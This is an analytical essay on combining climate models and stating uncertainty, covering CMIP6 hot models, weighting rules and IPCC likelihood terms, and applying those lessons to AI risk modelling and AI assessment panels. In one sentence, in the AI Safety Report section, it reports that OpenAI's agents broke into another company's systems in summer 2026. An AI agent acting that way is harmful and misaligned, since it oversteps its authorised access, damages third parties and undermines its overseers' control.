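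In *Estimating Climate Sensitivity Using Bayesian Model Averaging for CMIP Models*, Jiang, Shi and Raftery (2026) attribute 36% of the variance in warming by 2100 to future emissions, 43% to uncertainty about how strongly temperature responds to those emissions, and 21% to the remaining fluctuations.

The three sources of spread call for different responses. Governments can influence emissions, so a chart that presents the spread between scenarios as scientific ignorance hides the fact that it partly reflects their choices. Nobody can reduce natural variability, but engineers can allow for it. Only the spread due to model structure should shrink as the science improves, and even that can grow when scientists learn of a process they had left out.

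### The hot models of CMIP6

Climate sensitivity, the eventual warming after carbon dioxide doubles, varied widely among CMIP6 models. *How climate scientists should handle 'hot models'* (2022), a guest article in Carbon Brief, reports that it was above 5°C in 18% of the models and higher in 27% of them than in any model of the previous generation.

The hot models were not obviously bad. Gavin Schmidt, in *#NotAllModels* (2021), pointed out that CMIP6 as a whole simulated the Southern Ocean, sea ice and rainfall better than its predecessor. The Australian research centre CLEX (2021) counted 17 models with high climate sensitivity, some of them from highly respected institutions, and advised against rejecting their results out of hand.

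Other evidence pointed to a narrower range. A 2020 review led by Steven Sherwood combined the temperature record since the nineteenth century, traces of ancient climates, and studies of individual physical processes. It estimated a 66% probability that climate sensitivity lies between 2.6°C and 4.1°C, and a 90% probability that it lies between 2.2°C and 4.9°C. If climate sensitivity were very high, the Earth should have warmed more since 1850 than it has, and the last ice age should have been colder than the geological evidence suggests. Both arguments are uncertain, because air pollution has masked an unknown amount of recent warming and ice age temperatures have to be inferred indirectly. But the sources of uncertainty are different, so they are unlikely to bias the estimate in the same direction, whereas related models can share errors.

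Many of the hot models also reproduced past temperatures poorly, and those tested on the last ice age did not simulate it well.

In 2021 the IPCC gave a best estimate of 3°C for climate sensitivity, with a likely range of 2.5°C to 4°C and a very likely range of 2°C to 5°C. It plotted the CMIP6 models' sensitivities next to these ranges for comparison, but did not use them directly as evidence. Treating the share of models above 5°C as a probability would have given an 18% chance of a sensitivity that high, while the IPCC's very likely range leaves about 5%.

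The IPCC still needed models to project warming year by year. It averaged the results of three studies that had weighted the CMIP6 models by how well they matched observed warming. It then combined this average with the output of an emulator, a simple and fast model set to the assessed climate sensitivity. The resulting "assessed warming" for 2100 was 0.2°C to 0.7°C lower than the unweighted average of the models, depending on the scenario.

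Lowering a projection in this way could easily have looked like picking convenient results. The IPCC could defend its choice well because most of its reasons came from outside the models and other scientists could check them.

### Advice to people who had been averaging

The IPCC published its assessed warming only as global averages, along with estimates of sea level. Researchers who needed local detail, such as daily temperatures and rainfall for a study of wheat yields in one province, had to go back to the raw CMIP6 output. Many researchers kept averaging all the models, and some found worse impacts than earlier studies had, partly because the new models were hotter. On the day the IPCC's report came out, Gavin Schmidt wrote that the most useful thing scientists could do for public understanding was to "stop talking about the multi-model mean".

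The Carbon Brief article offers two alternatives. One is to leave out models whose response is implausibly weak or strong. The article recommends judging this by the transient climate response, the warming when carbon dioxide has doubled after a gradual rise, because it is closely related to the warming already observed. Keeping only models between 1.4°C and 2.2°C on this measure reproduces the IPCC's global projections and discards 40% of the models. Screening on climate sensitivity instead would discard 60%.

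Screening models by climate sensitivity is a practical fix, but the remaining models' agreement with the IPCC's projections does not independently confirm those projections, because the IPCC's own range determines which models stay. Screening also discards useful results. For example, projections of drought in south-western North America differ greatly between models for reasons that have little to do with sensitivity.

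The other alternative is to compare models at the same level of warming instead of in the same year. A hot model may reach 2°C in 2040 and a cooler one in 2055, but both can help show what a world at 2°C would be like. Analysts can then use every model, and can study how bad 2°C would be separately from when it will come. Governments also need to know when it will come, and they have to get that from other evidence. The method also assumes that the speed of warming makes little difference, which is not always true.

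The article supports keeping the hot models for studying unlikely but very damaging outcomes. That seems right, because a sensitivity above 5°C remains possible and its consequences are worth studying. Hot models are misleading only when people treat the number of them as a measure of how likely their results are.

### A rule for weighting models

Screening gives each model a weight of one or zero. Reto Knutti and colleagues proposed a more gradual rule in 2017, which rewards models for matching observations and penalises them for duplicating one another:

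w_i = exp(−D_i²/σ_D²) / (1 + Σ_{j≠i} exp(−S_ij²/σ_S²))

Here w_i is the weight of model i, D_i is the distance between its results and the observations, and S_ij is the distance between its results and those of model j. The analyst chooses the constants σ_D and σ_S. A small σ_D makes the weight fall quickly as errors grow, and σ_S determines how similar two models must be to count as near-duplicates. The top of the fraction is close to 1 for an accurate model and close to 0 for a poor one. The bottom is 1 for a model unlike any other and 2 for a model with one exact copy, so the two copies together count as one model. Finally, the analyst scales the weights to add up to 1.

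Suppose there are four models, with invented numbers. The last two are near-copies, 0.2σ_S apart, and all other pairs are far apart.

| Model | Climate sensitivity | D/σ_D | Top of fraction | Bottom of fraction | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8°C | 0.5 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 45% |
| 2 | 3.0°C | 0.6 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 41% |
| 3 | 5.2°C | 1.2 | 0.24 | 1.96 | 7% |
| 4 | 5.4°C | 1.2 | 0.24 | 1.96 | 7% |

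The plain average is 4.1°C. The weighted average is

0.45 × 2.8 + 0.41 × 3.0 + 0.07 × 5.2 + 0.07 × 5.4 ≈ 3.2°C.

Accounting for accuracy alone would lower the average to about 3.5°C, and the penalty for duplication accounts for the rest of the decrease. Models 1 and 2 are not penalized for their similar sensitivities, because S compares their simulated climates, such as maps of temperature and rainfall.

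### What the weights depend on

The analyst's choices can matter as much as the data. In the same example, halving σ_D lowers the average to 2.9°C, and doubling it raises the average to 3.6°C.

The method's developers have a reasonable way to choose σ_D. They pretend that one model is the real world, weight the other models by how well they match its past, and check whether the weighted range captures its future. They repeat this test with each model in turn. Brunner and colleagues used the smallest σ_D for which the 10% to 90% range captured more than 80% of these pretend worlds (Grusdt, Perrette and Robinson, 2026, *On combining climate models into weighted ensembles*). The test guards against overconfident weights, but it compares models only with other models, so it would not detect an error that they all share.

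The choice of what to compare with observations can matter even more. Suppose the distances in the table came from temperature, and the distances for rainfall were reversed, with the first two models at 1.2 and the last two at 0.5 and 0.6. Applying the same rule to rainfall would then give an average of 4.4°C, higher than the plain average. Grusdt and colleagues constructed a similar case with two artificial models. The first received 88% of the weight when they used temperature and 32% when they used air pressure. It received 79% when they used both at once, but 60% when they calculated the two sets of weights separately and averaged them.

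Scientists can reduce this freedom, but not remove it, by choosing a measure with a physical connection to the question and doing so before they see the results. According to Katzenberger and colleagues, no single measure identifies the best climate model for every purpose.

Good performance in the past may also be a poor guide to the future, as Henn and colleagues saw with AI climate models. Knutti and colleagues found in 2010 that past performance was only weakly related to how much change a model projected. A model can match observations because two errors cancel, as when an error in cloud amount offsets an error in how much water the clouds hold. Its developers may also have adjusted it to fit the same observations that analysts later use to score it.

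Two models may give similar results because they share code or because both are right. The penalty for duplication treats these cases alike, so it would take weight away from two good, independent models. Comparing the code would help, but centres use different programming languages and some do not let outsiders see their code.

Despite these objections, equal weights also reflect an assumption, and CMIP6 showed that it can be a bad one. Weighting is most convincing when the observations are directly relevant to the question and clearly separate the models, as recent warming did for many of the hot models. In other cases, it may be enough to remove only the severely unrealistic models.

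### Bayesian averaging in 2026

Bayesian methods start with an assumption about which weights are plausible and revise it using data. Grusdt and colleagues distinguish two ways of doing this. An analyst can score each model separately, as in the rule above, or score whole blends of models to find those that best match observations.

One test compared scoring models separately with scoring blends of them, using two models of almost equal quality and up to ten copies of the second. Scoring the models separately, with no penalty for duplication, reduced the first model's weight from about a half to one-eleventh as the number of copies grew. Scoring blends left that weight unchanged, because another copy of the second model cannot improve a blend that already contains it. Scoring blends therefore handles exact copies without a separate penalty.

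Blending also narrows the range of results, even before any data are used, because an average of several models is less extreme than the most extreme of them. In a test with 38 CMIP6 models, the 90% range of the original projections was on average 1.36 times as wide as the range of the blends before any data were used. With another common starting assumption, which favours nearly equal weights, the final range was extremely narrow and almost identical to the range before the data. Grusdt and colleagues therefore want analysts to publish their projections both before and after using the data. Anyone who combines models of AI risk in this way should do the same, since readers could otherwise mistake narrowing caused by averaging for something learned from the data.

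Grusdt and colleagues chose their weights to fit Sherwood's estimate of climate sensitivity, and projected less warming than the plain average of the models. Jiang and colleagues got the opposite result when they weighted 37 CMIP6 models by how well each matched observed global temperatures from 2016 to 2024. They estimated that every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide causes 0.58°C of warming, with a 90% range of 0.37°C to 0.79°C. The IPCC's estimate was 0.45°C, with a range of 0.27°C to 0.63°C.

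Jiang and colleagues argue that their approach is more transparent than the IPCC's because it relies less on expert judgement. They tested it on the years 1961 to 2014, and most observed temperatures fell within the predicted range. But nine years is a very short period for judging climate models, and El Niño made 2016, 2023 and 2024 unusually warm. Their formula also makes the weights sensitive to small differences in fit, since a model with twice the error variance of another receives about one twenty-third of the other's weight.

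The two estimates may also measure slightly different things. Jiang and colleagues relate all the simulated warming to carbon dioxide, although other gases and changes in air pollution also affect temperature. The IPCC's figure is for carbon dioxide alone. This could explain part of the gap, so the higher estimate is not strong evidence that the IPCC was wrong. The choice to use one variable over nine years is also a judgement, even if a computer calculates the weights.

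### Ensembles of AI risk models

AI risk researchers have also begun to propose ensembles. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts and sets out the field's unsolved problems. It concentrates on catastrophic misuse, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and on some ways people could lose control of AI.

The paper compares two leading methods, each of which some of its authors helped develop. In the scenario method, analysts choose a representative attack and divide it into steps. They estimate from past incidents how often attackers succeed without AI, and ask experts how much an AI system with a given test score would raise the chance of success at each step. A computer simulates the attack many times to produce a range for the annual damage. The other method uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes in which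 the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. It includes defences as well as attacks, and calculates the chance that the harm will exceed a threshold, which could trigger an audit or a pause in deployment.

Workshop participants largely agreed that the field will need several models, partly because different questions require different ones. Jackson and colleagues also argue that people can be more confident in models that give similar results despite different assumptions, and that differences in results show which assumptions matter most. They suggest averaging the results and cite Bayesian averaging in weather and climate research as a precedent.

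There are good reasons to use several risk models, but much weaker reasons to average their results. Bayesian averaging works well for weather because forecasters find out every day which models were right. There is no record of AI catastrophes to score risk models against, so the weights would have to come from opinion. Weighting the models equally would repeat the mistake people made with CMIP6, and would give the most influence to whichever research group produced the most variants of its model.

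Agreement between risk models may also be less reassuring than it looks. One set of models based on the scenario method relies on two tests, Cybench and BountyBench, to measure AI's hacking ability. Government institutes have also used Cybench in their joint testing. If other groups build on the same tests and consult the same few experts, a flaw in the tests or in the experts' judgment will affect all their results. Workshop participants also suspected that many current methods give only a lower bound on risk, because analysts can model only a fraction of the ways things might go wrong. Models that all leave out the same scenarios could agree closely on a figure that is far too low.

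Assumptions about structure alone can make models' results differ widely. Consider an attack with four steps, in which an AI system has a 50% chance of completing each one. If the steps are independent, the attack succeeds 0.5⁴, or about 6%, of the time. If a system that can do one step can always do the others, it succeeds 50% of the time. Most current models assume independence. Jackson and colleagues think this is rarely justified, because a system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. But a model with ten parameters has 45 pairs that might be related, and there is little data for estimating any of those relationships.

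A method from CMIP would help explain why two models disagree. Suppose one team's model puts the annual damage from some kind of attack at $10 million and another's at $80 million. The teams could exchange inputs and run both models again. If the first model gives $20 million with the second team's inputs, and the second gives $40 million with the first team's, then inputs account for a factor of two in the eightfold difference and model structure for a factor of four. The teams would learn much more from this than from the average of $45 million, and they would know to argue about structure first.

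Workshop participants liked the idea of a body like the IPCC that would compare AI risk models, but worried that political pressure would push its estimates down. They cited the IPCC, which they said had understated the pace of climate change relative to the upper range of model projections. This example is not very persuasive after CMIP6, because the upper range of its models was itself too high. The worry is still reasonable for AI, because companies would gain from low estimates. A panel that set aside the most alarming risk models would need to justify that decision as publicly as the IPCC did, using evidence from outside the models.

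### Disagreement among forecasters and evaluators

Risk models rely heavily on expert judgement, and the experts disagree widely. If ten experts put the chance of some disaster at 1% and ten others put it at 30%, the average is 15.5%, which none of them believes. An assessment would be more useful if it described the two groups and the assumption that divides them.

The experts disagree partly because they assume different future conditions. One may assume that investment keeps growing and another that governments restrict it, much as two climate models might be run under different emissions scenarios. Asking everyone to forecast under the same stated conditions would remove that part of the disagreement.

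The advice to compare climate models at the same level of warming also applies to AI. Experts who disagree about when an AI system will be able to carry out a major cyberattack on its own may still agree about what would happen if one could. Assessors can address the two questions separately, so that a dispute about dates doesn't prevent governments from preparing. As in climate science, this method is limited because the speed of change can affect the result. For example, hospitals and power companies would be much better prepared for such a system if it arrived in 2040 than if it arrived in 2028.

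A group of experts is also an ensemble of opportunity. According to Jackson and colleagues, few people understand both AI and a field such as biosecurity, and estimates from people who understand only one are less meaningful. Generalist forecasters with good records can sometimes match specialists, but nobody knows whether they can on questions as technical as how much a chatbot would help with one stage of an attack.

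Some researchers use language models to simulate experts, which is much cheaper than consulting real ones. In some studies the simulated estimates closely followed those of human experts, but other studies found them biased towards well-documented subjects and inconsistent between language models. Twenty experts simulated by one language model are closer to twenty copies of one model than to twenty opinions, and the spread of their answers mainly reflects the instructions given to the model. Using AI systems to estimate the danger from AI systems is also somewhat circular, especially if they come to recognise what the questions are for.

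Conflicting evaluation results need different treatment, because evaluators can test the system again. If one institute finds that a system completes 20% of a set of hacking tasks and another institute finds 60%, the two should look for the cause before anyone reports an average of 40%.

When results disagree about whether a system has a dangerous ability at all, the higher result usually deserves more attention. A low score may only mean that the evaluators gave the system poor tools or instructions, whereas a genuine success shows what it can do. But reporting only the highest of many results would be a mistake, because it may be high by chance. If a system succeeds in 10% of attempts and ten institutes each make 20 attempts, the chance that at least one institute finds a success rate of 25% or more is about 36%. Someone should repeat an unusually high result before a government relies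 on it.

### What can stand in for observations

Although nobody has observed the climate of 2100, scientists had good grounds for trusting some models less than others, because they could compare the models with past warming, much older climates and individual physical processes. AI risk modellers have rough but weaker counterparts to some of this evidence.

Records of past incidents are the closest equivalent to the temperature record. Analysts can use them to check whether a model of AI-assisted fraud would have predicted last year's losses. But Jackson and colleagues report that sources differ greatly in their estimates of damage, that companies may not report their failures, and that records of attacks rarely show whether AI was involved. The comparison will also become harder once most criminals use AI, because there will be few recent attacks without it to serve as a baseline.

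Controlled experiments can test one part of a risk model. In an uplift study, researchers compare how well novices with and without access to an AI system do on a task such as breaking into a practice network. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing the result with the risk model's estimate before adding it to the model. Once the model includes the result, that result can no longer test it. Like checking how a climate model simulates clouds, this comparison can show that one step in the calculation is wrong, but success on one step doesn't validate the whole chain, and nobody can ethically run the last steps of a biological attack.

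Analysts can also vary the inputs and see how much the answer changes. There is little need to argue about an uncertain figure if doubling it makes hardly any difference, but if the conclusion changes, analysts know to look for better evidence on that figure. Jackson and colleagues propose such checks as a substitute when there are no outcomes to compare, and acknowledge that the checks cannot show that a model is accurate. A model could pass all of them and still omit the way the disaster eventually happens.

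Climate scientists could rule out some high values of climate sensitivity because several kinds of evidence, with unrelated weaknesses, supported the same conclusion. For AI fraud and hacking, incident records and experiments could in time support a similar argument. For a loss of control, there are few incidents and no experiment that reproduces the whole event, so a range that reflects the uncertainty will have to stay wide. An assessment panel that published a narrow range would need to explain which evidence justified it.

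### When agreement on the ranking is enough

Governments often need to choose between measures, and may not need to know the size of a risk to do so. Jackson and colleagues suggest that for such decisions, agreement on which measure works best may matter more than accurate estimates of the damage.

Suppose three risk models give estimates of $2 million, $20 million and $200 million for the yearly damage from AI-assisted fraud. In all three, better identity checks would prevent half of the damage, staff training a fifth and public warnings a twentieth. If the measures cost the same and a ministry has already decided to pay for one, it should choose the identity checks whichever model it uses.

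The disagreement does matter if the ministry has not yet decided whether to spend anything. Checks costing $5 million a year would save $1 million according to the first model and $100 million according to the third. The ranking also doesn't help in applying a rule that stops a company from releasing a system when the expected damage exceeds $50 million, since the damage exceeds that limit in only one of the three models. Jackson and colleagues therefore think that thresholds may call for cautious assumptions and upper estimates, while rougher or lower estimates may be good enough for choosing between measures.

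Even a unanimous ranking can be wrong if the models share a mistaken assumption. All three might favour identity checks because all are built on the assumption that criminals will impersonate customers. If criminals used AI to attack the banks' software instead, the checks would do little, and the agreement would have given the ministry false confidence. Before relying on a ranking, the ministry should ask for at least one model that represents the crime differently.

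If that model reverses the ranking, the ministry can look for a measure that works tolerably well in both cases. Suppose identity checks would prevent 50% of the damage in the original models but only 5% in the new one, while staff training would prevent 20% and 25%. A ministry with no good reason to favor either the original models or the new one might sensibly choose training. Training would prevent less damage than identity checks if the original models were right, but the ministry would avoid the risk of spending its whole budget on a measure that barely worked.

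## Stating confidence and recording dissent

Assessment authors have to tell readers how sure they are of their findings. IPCC authors do this with fixed terms that have published definitions. Experiments suggest that most readers misunderstand these terms, and some scholars argue that the need to reach agreement leads authors to understate the danger. The two AI reports of 2026 use looser terms and disclose little about where their writers disagreed.

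### Confidence and likelihood

The *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defined the two scales that IPCC authors use, confidence and likelihood. Before that, Working Group I mostly gave likelihoods, while Working Group II mixed likelihood with confidence, according to the IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* (2010).

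Confidence describes how much the authors trust a finding. They rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and the agreement as low, medium or high. They combine the two ratings into one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. There is no formula for this, so two teams with the same ratings could choose different levels. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors give only the two ratings.

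Likelihood is the probability that something is true or will happen.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The bands overlap, so an outcome with a 97% chance counts as likely, very likely and extremely likely. Authors should not write "about as likely as not" when they mean they don't know.

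Authors choose a scale based on how much they know. If they know that something will increase but not by how much, they state their confidence in the increase. They give the likelihood of an event only when they have high or very high confidence in the finding, and then they don't have to state that confidence.

### How one finding became "extremely likely"

In 2013 the IPCC concluded that it was "extremely likely" that people had caused more than half of the 0.6°C to 0.7°C of surface warming between 1951 and 2010. Temperature records, the physics of greenhouse gases, and climate model runs with and without human influences all supported this conclusion, so the IPCC had enough confidence to state a probability.

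The IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report compared the observed pattern of warming with the pattern each cause should produce. It estimated that greenhouse gases contributed between 0.5°C and 1.3°C, and that other human influences, mostly cooling from air pollution, contributed between −0.6°C and 0.1°C. The estimate for the sun and volcanoes together was −0.1°C to 0.1°C, and the estimate for natural variability was the same. Even at the top of their ranges, these two natural contributions would total 0.2°C, less than a third of the observed warming.

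The statistical studies implied that these ranges were "very likely", but the authors called them "likely" to allow for remaining uncertainties, such as how much the results depended on the period analysed. Another team might have judged differently, but readers can at least examine this judgement because the chapter explains it. Mastrandrea and colleagues call such an explanation a "traceable account" and ask for one behind every key finding.

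The IPCC had called a similar finding "likely" in 2001 and "very likely" in 2007. In 2021 it dropped the scale and said it was "unequivocal" that people have warmed the planet, a weaker claim than saying they caused most of the warming. Mastrandrea and colleagues allow authors to state a finding as fact when the evidence is overwhelming.

The IPCC's guidance note on uncertainty warns that groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it, and that authors stay too close to the figures in earlier reports. To counter this, it suggests that each author privately write down an estimate before the team discusses it.

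### Combining findings

Readers often need several findings to be true at once. Suppose a water company reads that summer droughts are likely to get worse in its region and that the main river is likely to lose meltwater. If each statement has a 66% chance of being true and the two are independent, the chance that both are true is

0.66 × 0.66 ≈ 44%.

If two independent findings each have a 66% chance of being true, the minimum for "likely" on the IPCC's scale, the chance that both are true is 44%, or "about as likely as not". With a third such finding, the chance that all are true falls to 29%, which is "unlikely". Even four independent findings that are each 90% certain have only a 66% chance of all being true.

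But the findings may not be independent. If both depend on the same change in the weather, the chance that both are true could be as high as 66%. If one tends to rule out the other, it could be as low as 32%. These figures assume that each finding has a 66% chance of being true, the bottom of the "likely" range, so the true figures could be much higher. The company can't work out the combined chance from two ratings of "likely", so if many readers need it, the authors should assess it themselves.

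If a report lists ten independent dangers, each with a 10% chance of happening, then each one is "very unlikely", but the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. This matters for AI assessments because they usually treat each risk in its own section.

### How readers understand the words

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports*, tested the scale on 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community. The volunteers read 13 sentences taken or adapted from the IPCC's 2007 report. For each sentence, they estimated the probability the authors had in mind and the lowest and highest values the authors could have meant. One group of 65 saw only the sentences. Another group of 67 could also look up the IPCC's definitions at any time.

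| Term | Answers entirely within the IPCC's band, without definitions | With definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 3% | 6% |
| Likely | 8% | 16% |
| Unlikely | 9% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | 5% | 8% |

This is a strict test, because a volunteer who thought "very likely" meant 85% to 95% would fail it. But some mistakes were large. Even with the definitions available, 52% of volunteers gave "very unlikely" a minimum probability above 10%.

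The researchers had reworded four sentences to get enough examples of the "unlikely" terms, which produced confusing double negatives, such as the statement that heat waves are very unlikely *not* to become more frequent. This may have worsened the results for those terms, but it can't explain the results for "very likely", because the researchers didn't reword those sentences.

A much larger study followed, with almost 11,000 people in 25 samples and 17 languages. Budescu (2016) told an IPCC meeting, in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, that people's estimates in every sample were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. So readers underestimate the chance of what the IPCC calls "very likely" and overestimate the chance of what it calls "very unlikely".

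Half of the experiment tested a possible remedy, which was to put the percentages in the sentence itself, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". Participants who saw the percentages gave answers that matched the IPCC's definitions more often, distinguished the terms better, and gave narrower ranges. Their interpretations also differed less between languages, which is useful for a report that governments read in translation.

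Changing the definitions also helped, though most answers still did not match them. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) based new bands on how Americans use the words in daily life. About 40% of British and Australian participants' answers were consistent with these bands, compared with 26% for the IPCC's bands.

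Budescu recommended both printing the percentages and changing the bands. Printing the percentages seems clearly worthwhile, since it adds only a few characters and worked everywhere. New bands are harder to justify, because "very likely" would mean different things in old and new reports. In 2021 the IPCC kept its bands and explained them in a footnote. An AI panel has no old reports to stay consistent with, so it could choose bands that suit readers from the start.

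### Do consensus reports understate the danger?

An overly cautious report may mislead even readers who understand every word. In *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* (2013), Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and two colleagues argued that scientists choose the less dramatic figure when in doubt, because they value restraint and fear the embarrassment of a false alarm more than that of a missed danger. The need for consensus could make this worse, because the most cautious member of a group can hold back the rest. Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, note that institutions have often rewarded certainty and discouraged scientists from talking openly about risks.

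The main evidence comes from sea level. The IPCC's best estimate in 2001 implied a rise of less than 2 millimetres a year after 1990, but satellites measured 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. In 2007 the IPCC projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. This range left out any future acceleration in the flow of the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets, because models could not yet simulate it. The IPCC disclosed this omission and said it could not give an upper limit. But the highest figure in the 2001 report had been 88 centimetres, so a planner who compared only the top figures would have thought the danger had shrunk. In 2013, when the IPCC could include more of the ice sheets' contribution, the top of its range for high emissions was 98 centimetres.

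Projections of warming have a better record. Zeke Hausfather and three colleagues compared 17 projections, from models published between 1970 and 2007, with the temperatures that followed. Ten matched the observations, and 14 did so after the researchers corrected for differences between the assumed and actual changes in greenhouse gases and other influences. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, overestimated the rate of warming, and so did many of the hot models of CMIP6 when researchers used them to simulate past temperatures.

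A general habit of caution would probably have affected the warming projections too. Authors seem to have left fast-moving ice out of the headline range because they had no usable model of it, whereas they did have usable models of warming. Caution may still have played a part, because they could have asked ice experts for rough estimates and chose not to. To settle the question, someone would have to count all the IPCC projections that can now be checked, not just the best-known failures.

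Estimating much of AI risk is more like projecting changes in the ice sheets than projecting global temperature, because AI risk modellers, like ice-sheet modellers, have to leave out what they can't yet calculate.

### Reporting unlikely but very damaging outcomes

Mastrandrea and colleagues had encouraged authors to describe the extremes as well as the middle of the range, since an improbable event can matter a great deal if severe or irreversible. The IPCC did this much more visibly in 2021. It projected that with very high emissions, the sea would likely rise by 63 to 101 centimetres by 2100, but added, with low confidence, that a rise approaching 2 metres "cannot be ruled out". The IPCC drew on a model in which tall ice cliffs collapse under their own weight, and on a survey of 22 ice-sheet experts, for the higher figure.

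A port authority can use both figures. It might design a warehouse with a 30-year life for the likely range, but choose a site for a chemical plant that could withstand 2 metres of sea-level rise. If it had received only the likely range, it would not have known to plan the two differently.

The IPCC also described "storylines", which trace what would happen if, for example, the climate turned out to be unusually sensitive. A storyline doesn't have to include a probability. Officials can use it to find out what they are unprepared for, but not to work out how much to spend.

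"Low confidence" means that the evidence is thin or disputed, so the real chance of a 2-metre rise could be higher or lower than most people would guess. A hurried reader could easily take the phrase to mean "improbable". The same distinction explains why the IPCC changed its wording on the Atlantic overturning circulation, the currents that carry heat northwards. In 2007 and 2013 it called a collapse this century "very unlikely". In 2021, with more doubts about the models, it expressed "medium confidence" that there would be no collapse before 2100. The IPCC could no longer defend a probability of 10% or less, but it had not necessarily decided that a collapse was more probable.

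### Words, scenarios and forecasts in the AI Safety Report

The 2026 AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) does not appear to define a scale of this kind, although it often uses the same terms. For instance, it states that AI will "likely" automate a wide range of cognitive tasks, but it gives no date, and readers can't tell whether "likely" means a 60% chance or a 95% chance.

They convey uncertainty in other ways. Sections end with the main gaps in the evidence, and the chapter on risks opens with a warning that including a risk doesn't imply that it is likely or severe. For the future of AI itself, they use four scenarios for 2030 from the OECD:

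- Progress stalls, and AI does in minutes some tasks that take people hours, but unreliably.
- Progress slows, and AI becomes a useful assistant that still can't learn new skills well.
- Progress continues, and AI completes many professional computer tasks that would take a person a month.
- Progress accelerates, and AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive work.

Bengio and colleagues call all four scenarios plausible and give no probabilities, because experts disagree about which is most likely. Climate scenario designers also gave no probabilities, and RCP8.5 shows the danger of leaving them out. A finance ministry that wants to avoid new spending can plan for stalled progress and truthfully say that the report called it plausible.

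The report gives numbers in places. In a pilot study, researchers asked forecasters how probable it was that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had made in the six years to 2024. The median answer was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate predictions. Forecasters put the probability at 18% if AI came to outperform human researchers on month-long projects. These numbers are more informative than a single word because readers can see that the two groups disagree and that the answer depends partly on an event they can watch for. On the IPCC's scale, 20% would be "unlikely" and 8% "very unlikely", and a reader who saw only those words could overlook a one-in-five chance of an enormous change.

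Giving a number instead of calling an outcome "plausible" also lets people check a forecast afterwards. Experts in another study cited in the report saw a 50% chance that AI would solve 55% of undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics test, by 2027, and 75% by 2030. Five months after the report came out, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI put the best score at 88%, on a set that included harder problems. One result can't show that the experts generally underestimate the pace of progress, but it is a reason to track the accuracy of their forecasts.

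Some claims have no marker of uncertainty. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lack the capabilities to cause a loss of control, which they define as AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. That summer, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. The claim may still have been true, since people did regain control, but it should have had a confidence level and a date, because new systems could make it false within months.

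### "Broad consensus" at the UN

The UN AI Panel's July 2026 report doesn't define a scale of confidence or likelihood either. Its executive summary warns that the gap between AI's capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", where "may" could mean a chance of one in a thousand or one in two.

The panel's members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings, where "unilateral" presumably means "unanimous". No member has to endorse every point, which is reasonable for 40 people covering topics from farming to cyberattacks. But the disclaimer applies equally to every sentence, so readers can't tell whether a given finding had 40 supporters or 25. This supports the complaint by Tucker, Dignum and colleagues that the panel obscured disagreement it was supposed to document.

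The panel does better when it reports disagreement in the research it reviewed. It sets out economic forecasts that range from a productivity gain of under 1% over ten years to a tenfold rise in output if machines take over nearly all work. It also cites a survey from which a labour minister can learn that economists, AI researchers and other forecasters disagreed much more about how labour markets would absorb AI than about how fast AI would advance.

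Even here, a traceable account would help readers. In the main text, the panel gives the survey's median for the United States as a 1.2% annual contribution from AI to productivity growth by 2030. In a footnote, it describes the same 1.2% as total productivity growth. If the footnote is right, AI's share could be much smaller.

Both AI bodies could adopt the IPCC's confidence scale without waiting for better data. For example, the AI panel compares young American workers, who have lost jobs in occupations exposed to AI, with Danish workers, who have not. On the IPCC's scale, the claim that national institutions explain the difference might get "limited evidence, medium agreement" and no confidence level. Readers would then know not to base a training policy on it.

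The likelihood scale would be useful less often, because few findings about AI support a probability. When a finding does, the authors should give the probability as a number. They should also assess causes and effects separately, as Mastrandrea and colleagues advise. For example, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop and use dangerous biological agents, but that the extent of the resulting risk is poorly understood. Those two claims could carry very different levels of confidence.

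### Ways to record disagreement

The IPCC's principles call for its reports to represent differing scientific views. Its authors are also supposed to decide early on which questions need a range of views and which need a single collective finding. AI panels have more reason to do this, because the field is younger and, as Velasco and colleagues point out, scientists have no consensus even on what AI is or what effects it can have.

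A minority note lets dissenters explain their reasons, as Ireland's representative did in the interim AI Safety Report. This is useful because readers can then judge those reasons. But people tend to write notes only when they feel strongly, and a note from one member can look as weighty as a note from fifteen.

Dissenters can also sign their names, as judges on the US Supreme Court do. Readers can then check whether a dissenter knows the subject or has a financial interest in it. But some people will keep quiet if they have to sign. Some members of the UN AI Panel work for technology companies, and others live in countries whose governments punish public criticism.

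Votes show how large a disagreement is. The US Federal Reserve publishes how each member of its interest rate committee voted, and American drug advisory panels vote in public. A panel of 40 could describe both a 39 to 1 vote and a 28 to 12 vote as broad consensus, but a government should treat them differently. However, votes don't settle scientific questions. A specialist in children's rights may have no basis for an opinion on chip supply, so members should be able to abstain for lack of expertise. The panel could publish totals without names.

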